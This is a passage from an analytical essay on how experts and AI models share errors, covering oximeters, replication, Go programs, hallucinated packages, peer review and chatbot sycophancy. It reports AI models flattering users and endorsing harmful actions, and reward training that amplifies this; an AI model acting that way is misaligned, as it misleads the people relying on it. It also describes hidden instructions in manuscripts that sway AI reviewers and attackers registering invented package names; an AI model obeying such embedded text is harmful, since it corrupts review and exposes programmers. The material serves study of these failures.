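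Buying a different brand may not solve the problem. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* tested five fingertip models that England's health service had lent to COVID patients, using 11,018 pairs of readings from 903 people in intensive care. All five overestimated oxygen when the true level was low, which is when the mistake is most dangerous. A hospital that compared the five devices with one another could have missed this shared bias.

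Checking oximeters, unlike checking flecainide, didn't require a large trial. Hospitals take arterial blood samples every day, so anyone could compare them with the oximeter readings. But manufacturers had no reason to act, and doctors couldn't fix the devices themselves because the formulas inside are trade secrets. Nor can doctors subtract a point or two from each reading, because the size of the error varies from patient to patient.

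American regulation also helped preserve the error. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a faster route for devices that are substantially similar to ones it already approved. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix for Pulse Oximeters* argues that this route carried the bias of 1980s technology into the devices on sale today.

In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but didn't require it. Sleep Review describes a study of the documents that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Before the recommendation, 4.1% of them contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin color. Since 2016, 25% have. (A company could have run the tests without mentioning them in the summary, so these figures may understate how many did.)

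The FDA first warned in 2021 that skin tone can affect pulse oximeter readings, according to MedTech Dive, and then missed its target of publishing draft guidance in the 2024 fiscal year. It published the draft in January 2025. The FDA asks companies to test more people, to measure skin tone with an instrument as well as by eye, and to label devices that perform equally well across skin tones. It expects that some existing oximeters already meet the new standard. The draft doesn't cover the many oximeters sold directly to consumers as wellness products.

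FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) is still a draft, and its recommendations wouldn't be binding even in final form. In October 2026, 36 years after Jubran and Tobin's study, the agency put finishing it on a second-tier list of priorities for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

CAST and the oximeters suggest that exposing a shared error is a very different problem from correcting it. CAST produced a count of deaths that doctors and regulators could hardly ignore, and doctors could prescribe something else. The oximeter studies showed a modest average error that fell mostly on a minority of patients, in a device with no obvious replacement. Many AI biases will probably be more like the oximeter error. If a popular model slightly misjudges the symptoms of one group of patients, a researcher may publish a convincing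 study and still wait years for the companies to respond.

### Findings that other laboratories couldn't repeat

Scientists check for errors by having a different team repeat an experiment. In "Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science" (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. In the original papers, 97% of the studies had statistically significant results, compared with 36% in the repeats. The effects in the repeats were on average about half as large.

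Scientists can produce this many doubtful findings even if every laboratory works independently. Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Their experiments detect half of the true ideas and give false positives for 5% of the 900 false ones. That produces 50 correct positive results and 45 false ones. If journals publish only positive results, nearly half the published findings are wrong. The laboratories make their errors independently, but journals select the errors that point in the same direction, and everyone reads the same journals.

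A failed replication doesn't prove the original was wrong. The second team may have been unlucky, or may have changed something that mattered. But later projects found broadly similar problems. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with much larger samples and got significant results in the original direction for 13. SCORE, a more recent project, tested claims from 164 papers across the social and behavioral sciences and confirmed about half.

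Many researchers already suspected which findings were weak. Before Camerer and colleagues ran their replications, they let other scientists bet on the outcomes. The betting prices implied that about 63% of the findings would replicate, and 62% did. The prices were also good at distinguishing the findings that held up from those that didn't. So scientists had plenty of independent judgement about these papers, but they ordinarily have little to gain from saying that a colleague's result looks wrong, and a small betting market gave them a reason to reveal what they thought.

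Researchers can keep using a weak finding after it has been exposed. In "Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones", Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) followed the papers in three of these replication projects. Papers whose findings failed to replicate got about 16 more citations a year than the others. The gap didn't change after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed findings mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suspect that reviewers apply lower standards to results they find interesting.

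A large-scale test of the psychology papers came about seven years after publication, and citation habits had barely changed several years after that. Training on this literature would usually expose a language model to the original claim without the correction, unless its developers gave the correction more weight.

### Dermatologists and AI models on the same images

The history of medicine shows that experts can share errors, but it doesn't show whether they share more errors than AI models do. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using 656 photographs of skin lesions. Two dermatologists and two AI models had judged whether each lesion was cancerous, and a biopsy showed whether they were right.

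Toups and colleagues measured how often two dermatologists were both right or both wrong, and did the same for two AI models. Both pairs did this more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists exceeded that baseline by more. This supports the claim that critics of AI compare it with an ideal. On this evidence, replacing two dermatologists with two models wouldn't have reduced the variety of opinion.

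With only two dermatologists and two models, however, the result may reflect these particular judges more than dermatologists or models in general. Both models also date from 2020 or earlier. Although the models were less alike overall than the dermatologists, the overlap between the models' errors varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, the two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have, and on the lightest skin, 1.5 points less often. A patient with dark skin therefore had less to gain from a second model's opinion than a patient with light skin. The dermatologists' results showed no significant difference by skin tone.

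The models' results were more alike than expected by chance on images that both dermatologists got wrong, but not on images that both got right. This limits how much the models can correct the doctors, who most need help with the images they both got wrong.

Toups and colleagues also studied commercial AI services from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, the three services had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. All three failed on 12.9% of the recordings, compared with the roughly 2.7% expected if their errors had been independent.

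Improving the services did little for the people whom every service failed. Whenever a service got better between 2020 and 2022, the researchers checked which of its old mistakes it had fixed. On average, both rivals also made 27% of the mistakes that the service could have fixed, but these shared mistakes accounted for only 10% of its improvement. For example, Amazon's service began to classify correctly 78 texts that all three services had got wrong, but it also began to fail on 78 others that its rivals were already getting wrong. Competition was raising average accuracy but leaving most of the shared errors in place. These systems were older and narrower than today's language models, so the exact proportions may not apply to current models.

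### AI as a peer reviewer

Journals and conferences ask several experts to review a paper partly because one may notice what another misses. Some reviewers now have AI write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, analyzed about 76,000 reviews submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It estimated that AI had written 21% of them entirely.

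If two reviewers privately give a paper to the same chatbot, the editor receives two seemingly independent reviews that may be little more informative than one.

AI can still find mistakes that human reviewers miss. In "To Err Is Human", Bianchi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated tables, in papers on AI that had already passed peer review. Human experts checked 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). This is good evidence that AI can provide an independent check, because the original reviewers had let these mistakes through, and once someone points out a faulty equation, others can check it themselves.

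The count by Bianchi and colleagues is much weaker evidence about errors that a whole field believes. They deliberately left out questions of judgement, and their count would have missed any mistake that both GPT-5 and the experts accepted. If a reviewer in 1986 had asked a model trained on the medical literature of the day whether suppressing extra heartbeats would prevent deaths, the model would probably have repeated the standard reasoning, since most doctors had written the same. It might have caught an arithmetic error in a paper about flecainide while still accepting that mistaken reasoning.

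One could test whether AI can question a consensus it learned from by training a model only on text from before a medical reversal and asking it which standard treatments will fail. The 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez and colleagues collected would be a reasonable set of test cases. If the model did better than the doctors of the time, that would be strong evidence that it can.

### AI advice in the clinic

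Evidence from clinics is similar. "AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care" (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an AI tool that ran in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

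That is a substantial benefit, and it probably came from catching lapses by individual clinicians. But the doctors who reviewed the records decided what counted as an error. Reviewers using the same method in 1986 might have praised a tool that reminded doctors to prescribe flecainide. Patients' own reports of recovery don't depend on medical opinion in this way, and the study found no significant difference in them. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so the study might have missed a modest benefit.

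AI models can also share biases that lead them to recommend some care more often than doctors would. In "Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models", Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patient's description, such as race, income or housing. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they suggested mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as doctors considered justified.

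A hospital that consulted a second model might well have received the same biased advice. Yet the researchers could find the bias by changing one word in a case and checking whether the recommendation changed, without waiting for patients to recover or die. Doctors in the 1980s had no equally quick way to test their belief about extra heartbeats. But this kind of test only finds biases that somebody thinks to look for, and it wouldn't reveal a treatment that the models wrongly recommend to everyone.

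## Whether people who exploit a shared quirk expose it

Researchers who test AI models for bias have to guess where to look. People who can make money from a model's mistakes have a stronger reason to search, and they can find more victims when many models share the same mistake. Optimists can therefore argue that somebody will find any large shared quirk and that the damage will reveal it to everyone else.

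Suppose it costs $10,000 to find a quirk, and exploiting it earns $3,000 from the users of each model that has it. The search loses money if only one model has the quirk, but makes a profit of $5,000 if five models share it. Whether the search exposes the quirk is much less clear, because the exploiter usually earns more while nobody else knows about it.

### Manipulators who make prices more accurate

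The best theoretical support comes from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, modeled a market where one trader wants the price to reach a target regardless of the truth, and the other traders don't know the target. The less certain they are about it, the more accurate the price can become on average, because betting against the manipulator is more profitable and so more people have reason to learn the truth.

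Hanson and Oprea adapted a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle, and a simple version of it shows how this works. Let σᵥ be the typical gap between the true value and what everyone already expects. Let σᵤ be the typical size of orders that have nothing to do with the truth, including the manipulator's. If N traders pay to learn the true value, then

profit of each informed trader = σᵥσᵤ / (√N(N + 1))

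typical error left in the price = σᵥ / √(N + 1)

For a given number of informed traders, the error doesn't depend on σᵤ, because they place larger orders when there is more noise to hide them. But more noise raises their profit, so more traders will pay for research. If σᵥ is 10, σᵤ is 1 and research costs 1.9, two traders will pay for it and the price will typically miss by 5.8. If a manipulator doubles σᵤ, four traders will pay and the typical miss will fall to 4.5.

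This requires traders who know roughly what the manipulator is likely to want, so that they can allow for it, and who can find out the truth at a reasonable cost. In Hanson and Oprea's 2004 version, they must also not mind risk. Hanson's *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, adds that the result holds on average and "isn't an absolute guarantee", so a particular manipulative trade can still move the price the wrong way.

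Shared AI bias threatens the condition about finding out the truth. If a manipulator pushes a share worth 100 up to 110, and every trader's model also values it at 110, nobody sees an opportunity to profit by correcting the price. Hanson and Oprea's manipulator also loses money to the people who correct the price, whereas someone who exploits an AI quirk usually takes money from people who don't know about the quirk.

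Experiments with human traders give mixed results. Manipulation mostly failed in earlier laboratory markets, but *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) tested manipulators who had plenty of money, knew the true answer and were paid only for misleading the people who used the market to make forecasts. These manipulators destroyed the accuracy of the market's prices, although unaccepted offers remained informative. The experiment had only one session of each type.

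Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 real markets on the website Manifold. They placed bets that moved the price up or down by 5 percentage points in some markets and left the others alone. Other traders undid part of the change, but some of it was still visible 60 days later. This doesn't refute Hanson and Oprea's model, in which traders expect manipulators and do research in advance. Rasooly and Rozzi found that markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, or if another site ran a market on the same question and so provided an outside estimate. That estimate would probably help less if traders on both sites relied on similar AI models.

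### Go programs with the same blind spot

Programs have beaten the best human players at the board game Go since 2016. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games. It gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the danger.

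The attacking program isn't good at Go. According to the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, novices can beat the program, and KataGo lost from positions that a weak human player could easily have won. Human experts learned to carry out the attack themselves.

The same attack works on at least five other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the research team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Players who checked with a second program would therefore have had little warning.

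This case supports the optimistic argument, because a deliberate attack revealed a shared fault that years of ordinary play had not. But the attackers were researchers who wanted to publish what they found. Someone who won money by betting on games against these programs would have had a strong reason to keep the fault secret.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on positions based on the attack, and the retrained program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of them won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move.

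Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and the defender learned to counter them. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81% of its games against that defender at a shallower search depth. Building a Go program on a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness either.

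Defending against any one fixed attack was quick and easy. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, and people find the variations no harder to counter than the original. KataGo's developer kept adding positions to the training as players and researchers found new versions of the attack, but these examples didn't teach the program to counter the attack in general. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the fault comes from these programs learning by playing against themselves.

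### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers use packages, ready-made pieces of code that they download from public registries. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish harmful code under it.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to five models from four companies. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. A study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The open model in Churilov's test had caught up with the commercial ones, but the lowest rate in 2026 (3.63%) was no lower than the lowest in 2024 (3.59%).

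For an average pair of models, 22% of the names that either model invented were invented by both. All five models had 104 invented names in common. These were less than 5% of the 2,282 different names but made up 42% of all uses of invented names. They came up about 26 times each on average, compared with fewer than two for the other names. An attacker would therefore gain much more from a shared name than from one of the others, as the optimistic argument assumes.

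Yet attackers showed little interest. Within six months, people had registered real packages under only about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages carried harmful code. Churilov's list of shared names had accidentally been public for the whole period, but people registered names from it at about the same rate as other invented names, though the study was too small to detect less than a roughly tenfold increase. Cost is unlikely to explain the lack of interest, since Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160.

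The 1% excludes names that someone had already registered when the models produced them. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small models got wrong already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, Python's main package registry. These models were weaker than Churilov's, so the two results may not conflict.

Registering an invented name also hides the model's mistake. When a package doesn't exist, the installation fails and the programmer learns at once that the model was wrong, but after an attacker registers the name, the installation succeeds. This could also mislead a company trying to correct its model. Churilov describes a retraining method that checks the model's answers against the registry, so an attacker can make an invented name count as correct by registering it.

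Removing a harmful package also doesn't correct the models. The five models Churilov tested suggested at least 23 names of packages that registries had already removed for carrying malware. Some models may have learned these names while the packages still existed, but the suggestions are just as dangerous if somebody can register the names again.

### Instructions hidden from human readers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts on the preprint site arXiv. Some of the hidden instructions asked for a positive review, and some gave detailed guidance on evaluating the paper. Both kinds exploit a quirk common to many models, which may obey instructions in a document they are only supposed to assess.

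One excuse was that the instructions were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The 2025 analysis rejects this because the instructions consistently favored the authors.

People could find these instructions because the authors had posted their manuscripts publicly. A more careful author could put the instructions only in the confidential version for reviewers and delete them before publication, so the 18 cases probably understate the problem. The damage is also hard to see, because a paper that gets in unfairly looks like any other accepted paper, and authors who lose a place to it don't find out why.

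The International Conference on Machine Learning responded by classifying hidden instructions meant to win a favorable AI review as scientific misconduct. Among publishers, Elsevier prohibited reviewers from using AI, while Springer Nature allowed limited use if they disclosed it. Such rules may deter authors and reviewers, but they don't change the models. *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (December 2025) showed that hidden instructions could still sway AI reviewers.

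### When exploitation reveals a quirk

Exploitation is most likely to lead to a correction when people can see the harm, trace it to the model, and impose a cost on someone able to fix it:

| Quirk | Can people see the harm? | Can they trace it to the model? | Does it hurt someone who can fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go programs' blind spot | Yes, the program loses | Yes, from the record of moves | Somewhat, through the developer's reputation |
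| Invented package names | Only until someone registers the name | Often, if the programmer kept the conversation | Very little, since the programmer suffers most |
| Hidden instructions to reviewers | Rarely | Only if someone finds the hidden text | Somewhat, if the conference's reputation suffers |
| Overrated shares | Investors see a loss | Rarely, since prices fall for many reasons | Very little, since investors bear the loss |

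An exploiter can also keep the harm small enough to escape notice. Let x be how heavily someone exploits a quirk, with 1 as the maximum. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each month that the quirk disappears anyway, for example because a company replaces its model, and that heavy use adds a chance of exposure of 50% times x². The exploiter's expected earnings, measured in months of income at the maximum rate, are about

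x / (0.05 + 0.5x²)

At full strength, the scheme lasts about 1.8 months and earns about 1.8 months' income. At a little under a third of full strength, it lasts about ten months and earns the equivalent of 3.2 months' income at full strength. Exploiting the quirk less heavily therefore earns more and leaves it in place for longer. This depends on the risk of exposure rising faster than the income. If the two rose in proportion, the most profitable choice would be to exploit the quirk as heavily as possible.

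Some quirks have no exploiter. Pulse oximeters misread darker skin for decades without anyone exploiting the error, so no one's profits drew attention to it. Other quirks benefit people who have no reason to mention them. If ChatGPT overrates a company's shares and investors believe the forecast, the company can raise money more easily, and its managers may not know why investors are so keen.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

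Rewarding people for reporting flaws, as many software companies do, can make exposing a flaw more profitable than keeping quiet about it. In 2026, AI models made software flaws much easier to find, so software gives some idea of what happens when discovery is no longer the main obstacle.

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find security flaws in important software. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers:

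| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

About one reported flaw in eight had a patch. (More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside review, so some of them may be false alarms.)

The security company VulnCheck is more critical. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic's models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while the ledger gained 15 fixes.

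Cornelißen (2026) replies in *Glasswing* that some of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and that the figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Progress on open-source software has also been faster than the ledger suggests. By May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By November that proportion had doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

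Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people to check the findings. Anthropic acknowledged in October that it was short of reviewers, and it has begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault reports that 19 of the first 34 Stenberg examined weren't security flaws, and that he confirmed six as minor flaws. Each false alarm takes time that a maintainer could have spent fixing a real flaw.

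Companies that own their software have been quicker to fix flaws. In its first update on the project, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. These companies lose customers if attackers get in, and they can pay engineers to keep them out.

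Attacks exposed hardly any of these flaws. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Other security researchers were more likely than attackers to find a flaw before Anthropic did. VulnCheck says that another security team, AISLE, found and fixed one flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

AI models can both find software flaws and write patches for them, but the patches may be incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. The models often blocked some ways to exploit a flaw but left others open. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist one version of the ring attack but lost to the next. The test covered only six difficult flaws, so it doesn't show how well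 the models would patch routine ones.

A maintainer can repair a software flaw in the code for everyone who installs the update. But when five models from four companies invent the same package name, each company would have to train its own models to stop suggesting it.

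## Whether user complaints and retraining remove a quirk

A company can correct a mistake for all its users at once by retraining its model, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who can report mistakes. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two quirks in its models. It removed the first within days, but the second persisted after OpenAI had found its cause.

### An update that users liked

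On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with, flattered or validated users beyond what the facts supported. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

To train a model like this, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several rewards, such as one for correctness and another for safety. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

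Automated tests looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but some expert testers at the company thought its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it.

OpenAI had a correct, independent judgement but gave more weight to evidence that was not independent, because the company used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to help decide whether the training had worked. An AI judge that shares a model's mistakes has the same weakness.

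By Sunday the problem was obvious, and OpenAI added a corrective instruction to the hidden text that precedes every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over bad behavior even if users' ratings were good.

ChatGPT's flattery was unusually easy to correct. It increased suddenly, so users could compare ChatGPT with how they remembered it from the week before, and OpenAI still had the old version. If the same amount of flattery had developed gradually over two years, fewer people would have noticed, and restoring the old version would have meant losing two years of other improvements.

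### Goblins

The second quirk, a growing use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin", did appear gradually. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time.

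The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that most of the mentions came from one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. The "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response mentioned them about 78 times as often as the average response without that personality. OpenAI had trained the model with a reward for sounding Nerdy, and in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

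But a third of the goblins came from conversations without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI found that during training the habit had grown by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The company's explanation is a loop. The reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, OpenAI reused some of those answers as training examples, and the examples made the model more inclined to mention goblins in general. The training examples for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

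The first section's formula for how errors compound is b/(1 − a), where b is the new error in each round and a is the fraction carried over. Removing the faulty reward lowers b, but a stays high as long as the company reuses the model's answers in training, so the company also has to clean the training examples.

OpenAI did both, and it retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and the company added an instruction to suppress the habit. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction and bring the goblins back, so the habit was evidently still in the model.

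Mentioning goblins is about the easiest quirk to investigate, since anyone with access to the answers can search for the word. If a reward for sounding encouraging had slightly favored optimistic share-price forecasts, that bias could have spread in the same way, but OpenAI couldn't have found it by searching for a particular word.

### Whether the flattery went away

Restoring the old GPT-4o removed the extra sycophancy of the April update, but chatbots in general remained sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Among replies that took a side, the models on average endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

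The 49% figure seems to be a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so about 48 points more often. Another test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where voters had decided the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Reddit voters may be harsher than most people, but the researchers got similar results when they used paid raters instead.

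Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, examined whether sycophancy had changed over time. They sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard messages, each describing a decision and the way the user was leaning, and counted the arguments for and against the user's view. Every model gave more arguments for it than against it. Sycophancy had risen slightly since 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). They found no sign of the decline one would expect if complaints and retraining were steadily removing the tendency.

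Sycophancy in Google's models may have risen and then fallen, much as it did in GPT-4o. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, gave eight Gemini models 350 prompts designed to elicit agreement or flattery, such as demands for praise, and scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 models. The best Gemini 3.0 model scored about the same overall as Gemini 2.0 Flash (1.42 and 1.43). This evidence is weaker than that of the other two studies, because a Gemini model did the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample of its scores were Keough, three relatives and one other acquaintance.

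Keough also found that a short instruction to put truth above agreement lowered the average score across the eight models from 2.21 to 1.16. In seven of them, it worked better than an elaborate procedure that made the model reason about the user's claims first. But like the instruction about goblins, it works only when somebody includes it in the conversation.

### Whether users want to be flattered

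Companies have little reason to remove a quirk that customers enjoy. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. People whose chatbot took their side were afterwards about 25% more convinced they had been right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

Across the three experiments, people also rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in two of them they were about 13% more willing to come back for similar advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

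Conlon and Schwardmann got a more reassuring result from about 1,500 people and 30 tasks, which included investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing money with a stranger. People said which way they were leaning and then made a decision. Before deciding, some talked to a chatbot designed to resemble ChatGPT, and others talked to a version that also tried to make them confident in their leaning.

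| | Arguments on the user's side | Change in the gap between people who leaned opposite ways |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | −0.03, not significant |

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it moved people away from their initial leanings. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery, and people who used it did make smaller errors on tasks with a right answer. People found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference was only borderline significant.

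The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval in quarrels where people had something to feel guilty about. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount of flattery with a larger amount, mostly on tasks that few people would take personally. They acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where someone's identity or self-image is at stake. People may well prefer agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement than chatbots already give.

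In that case, user demand keeps sycophancy roughly where it is. When a company overshoots, as OpenAI did in April 2025, complaints bring sycophancy back to about its earlier level, but no lower.

Sycophancy is also an unusual shared bias, because the models push different users in different directions. If half of investors are optimistic about a share and half are pessimistic, flattering both groups does little to the price, but if most are optimistic, flattery pushes the price up. Information can instead bring people with opposite leanings closer together, as Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot did. That is welcome when the information is right, but when it is wrong, optimists and pessimists can end up making the same mistake.

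### How training magnifies a slight preference

Companies usually train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers human raters would prefer, and then train the chatbot to get high scores from it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic. In the idealized version of this training,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

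where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model can either agree or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing answer with probability q, a standard reward model gives it a reward that is higher by ln(q/(1 − q)). Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

(q/(1 − q))^β

If the model agreed 30% of the time to begin with, it ends up agreeing this often:

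| Raters who prefer agreement (q) | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Raters who lean only slightly towards agreement can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees. If they lean slightly towards disagreement, the same training nearly eliminates the problem. Moderate training has little effect on a model that starts out almost never agreeing with false claims, because it gives few agreeing answers for raters to reward.

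Real answers vary in quality, so the effect of training, at least when it is gentle, depends on the average reward for answers that agree with the user and for answers that correct them. Suppose raters prefer agreement by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that they prefer it by 95 to 5. If q is the share of raters who prefer agreement in each comparison, the average of ln(q/(1 − q)) is about −0.11, so training makes the model slightly less sycophantic even though agreement usually wins.

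Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favor answers that agree with the user. They took questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the AI's first answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing answers got the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward. As the theory predicts, choosing from more answers made the chatbot more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest.

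The researchers propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the example with q at 60%, a penalty of ln(1.5), or about 0.41, exactly cancels the raters' preference. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false claim, and so must know which claims are false. If the developer checks claims with a model that also treats the false claim as true, the penalty won't apply.

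Shapira and colleagues also suspect that sycophancy gets worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, because someone with a misconception tends to reward answers that repeat it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the person who asked.

Developers can correct some faults in a reward model directly. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, most of them close to the best available. For each bias, they compared the model's internal activity on pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as length, and then removed the part of the activity that tracked the difference. This reduced biases about length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers. Sycophancy was harder to remove this way, probably because it depends on context and has no simple internal marker.

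To fix the length bias, developers had trained newer reward models not to favor long answers, but Fein and colleagues found that some of these models gave correct answers lower scores for being long. Correcting a shared bias can introduce the opposite one, as may have happened when doctors stopped prescribing flecainide to patients it might have helped.

### Whether raters are to blame

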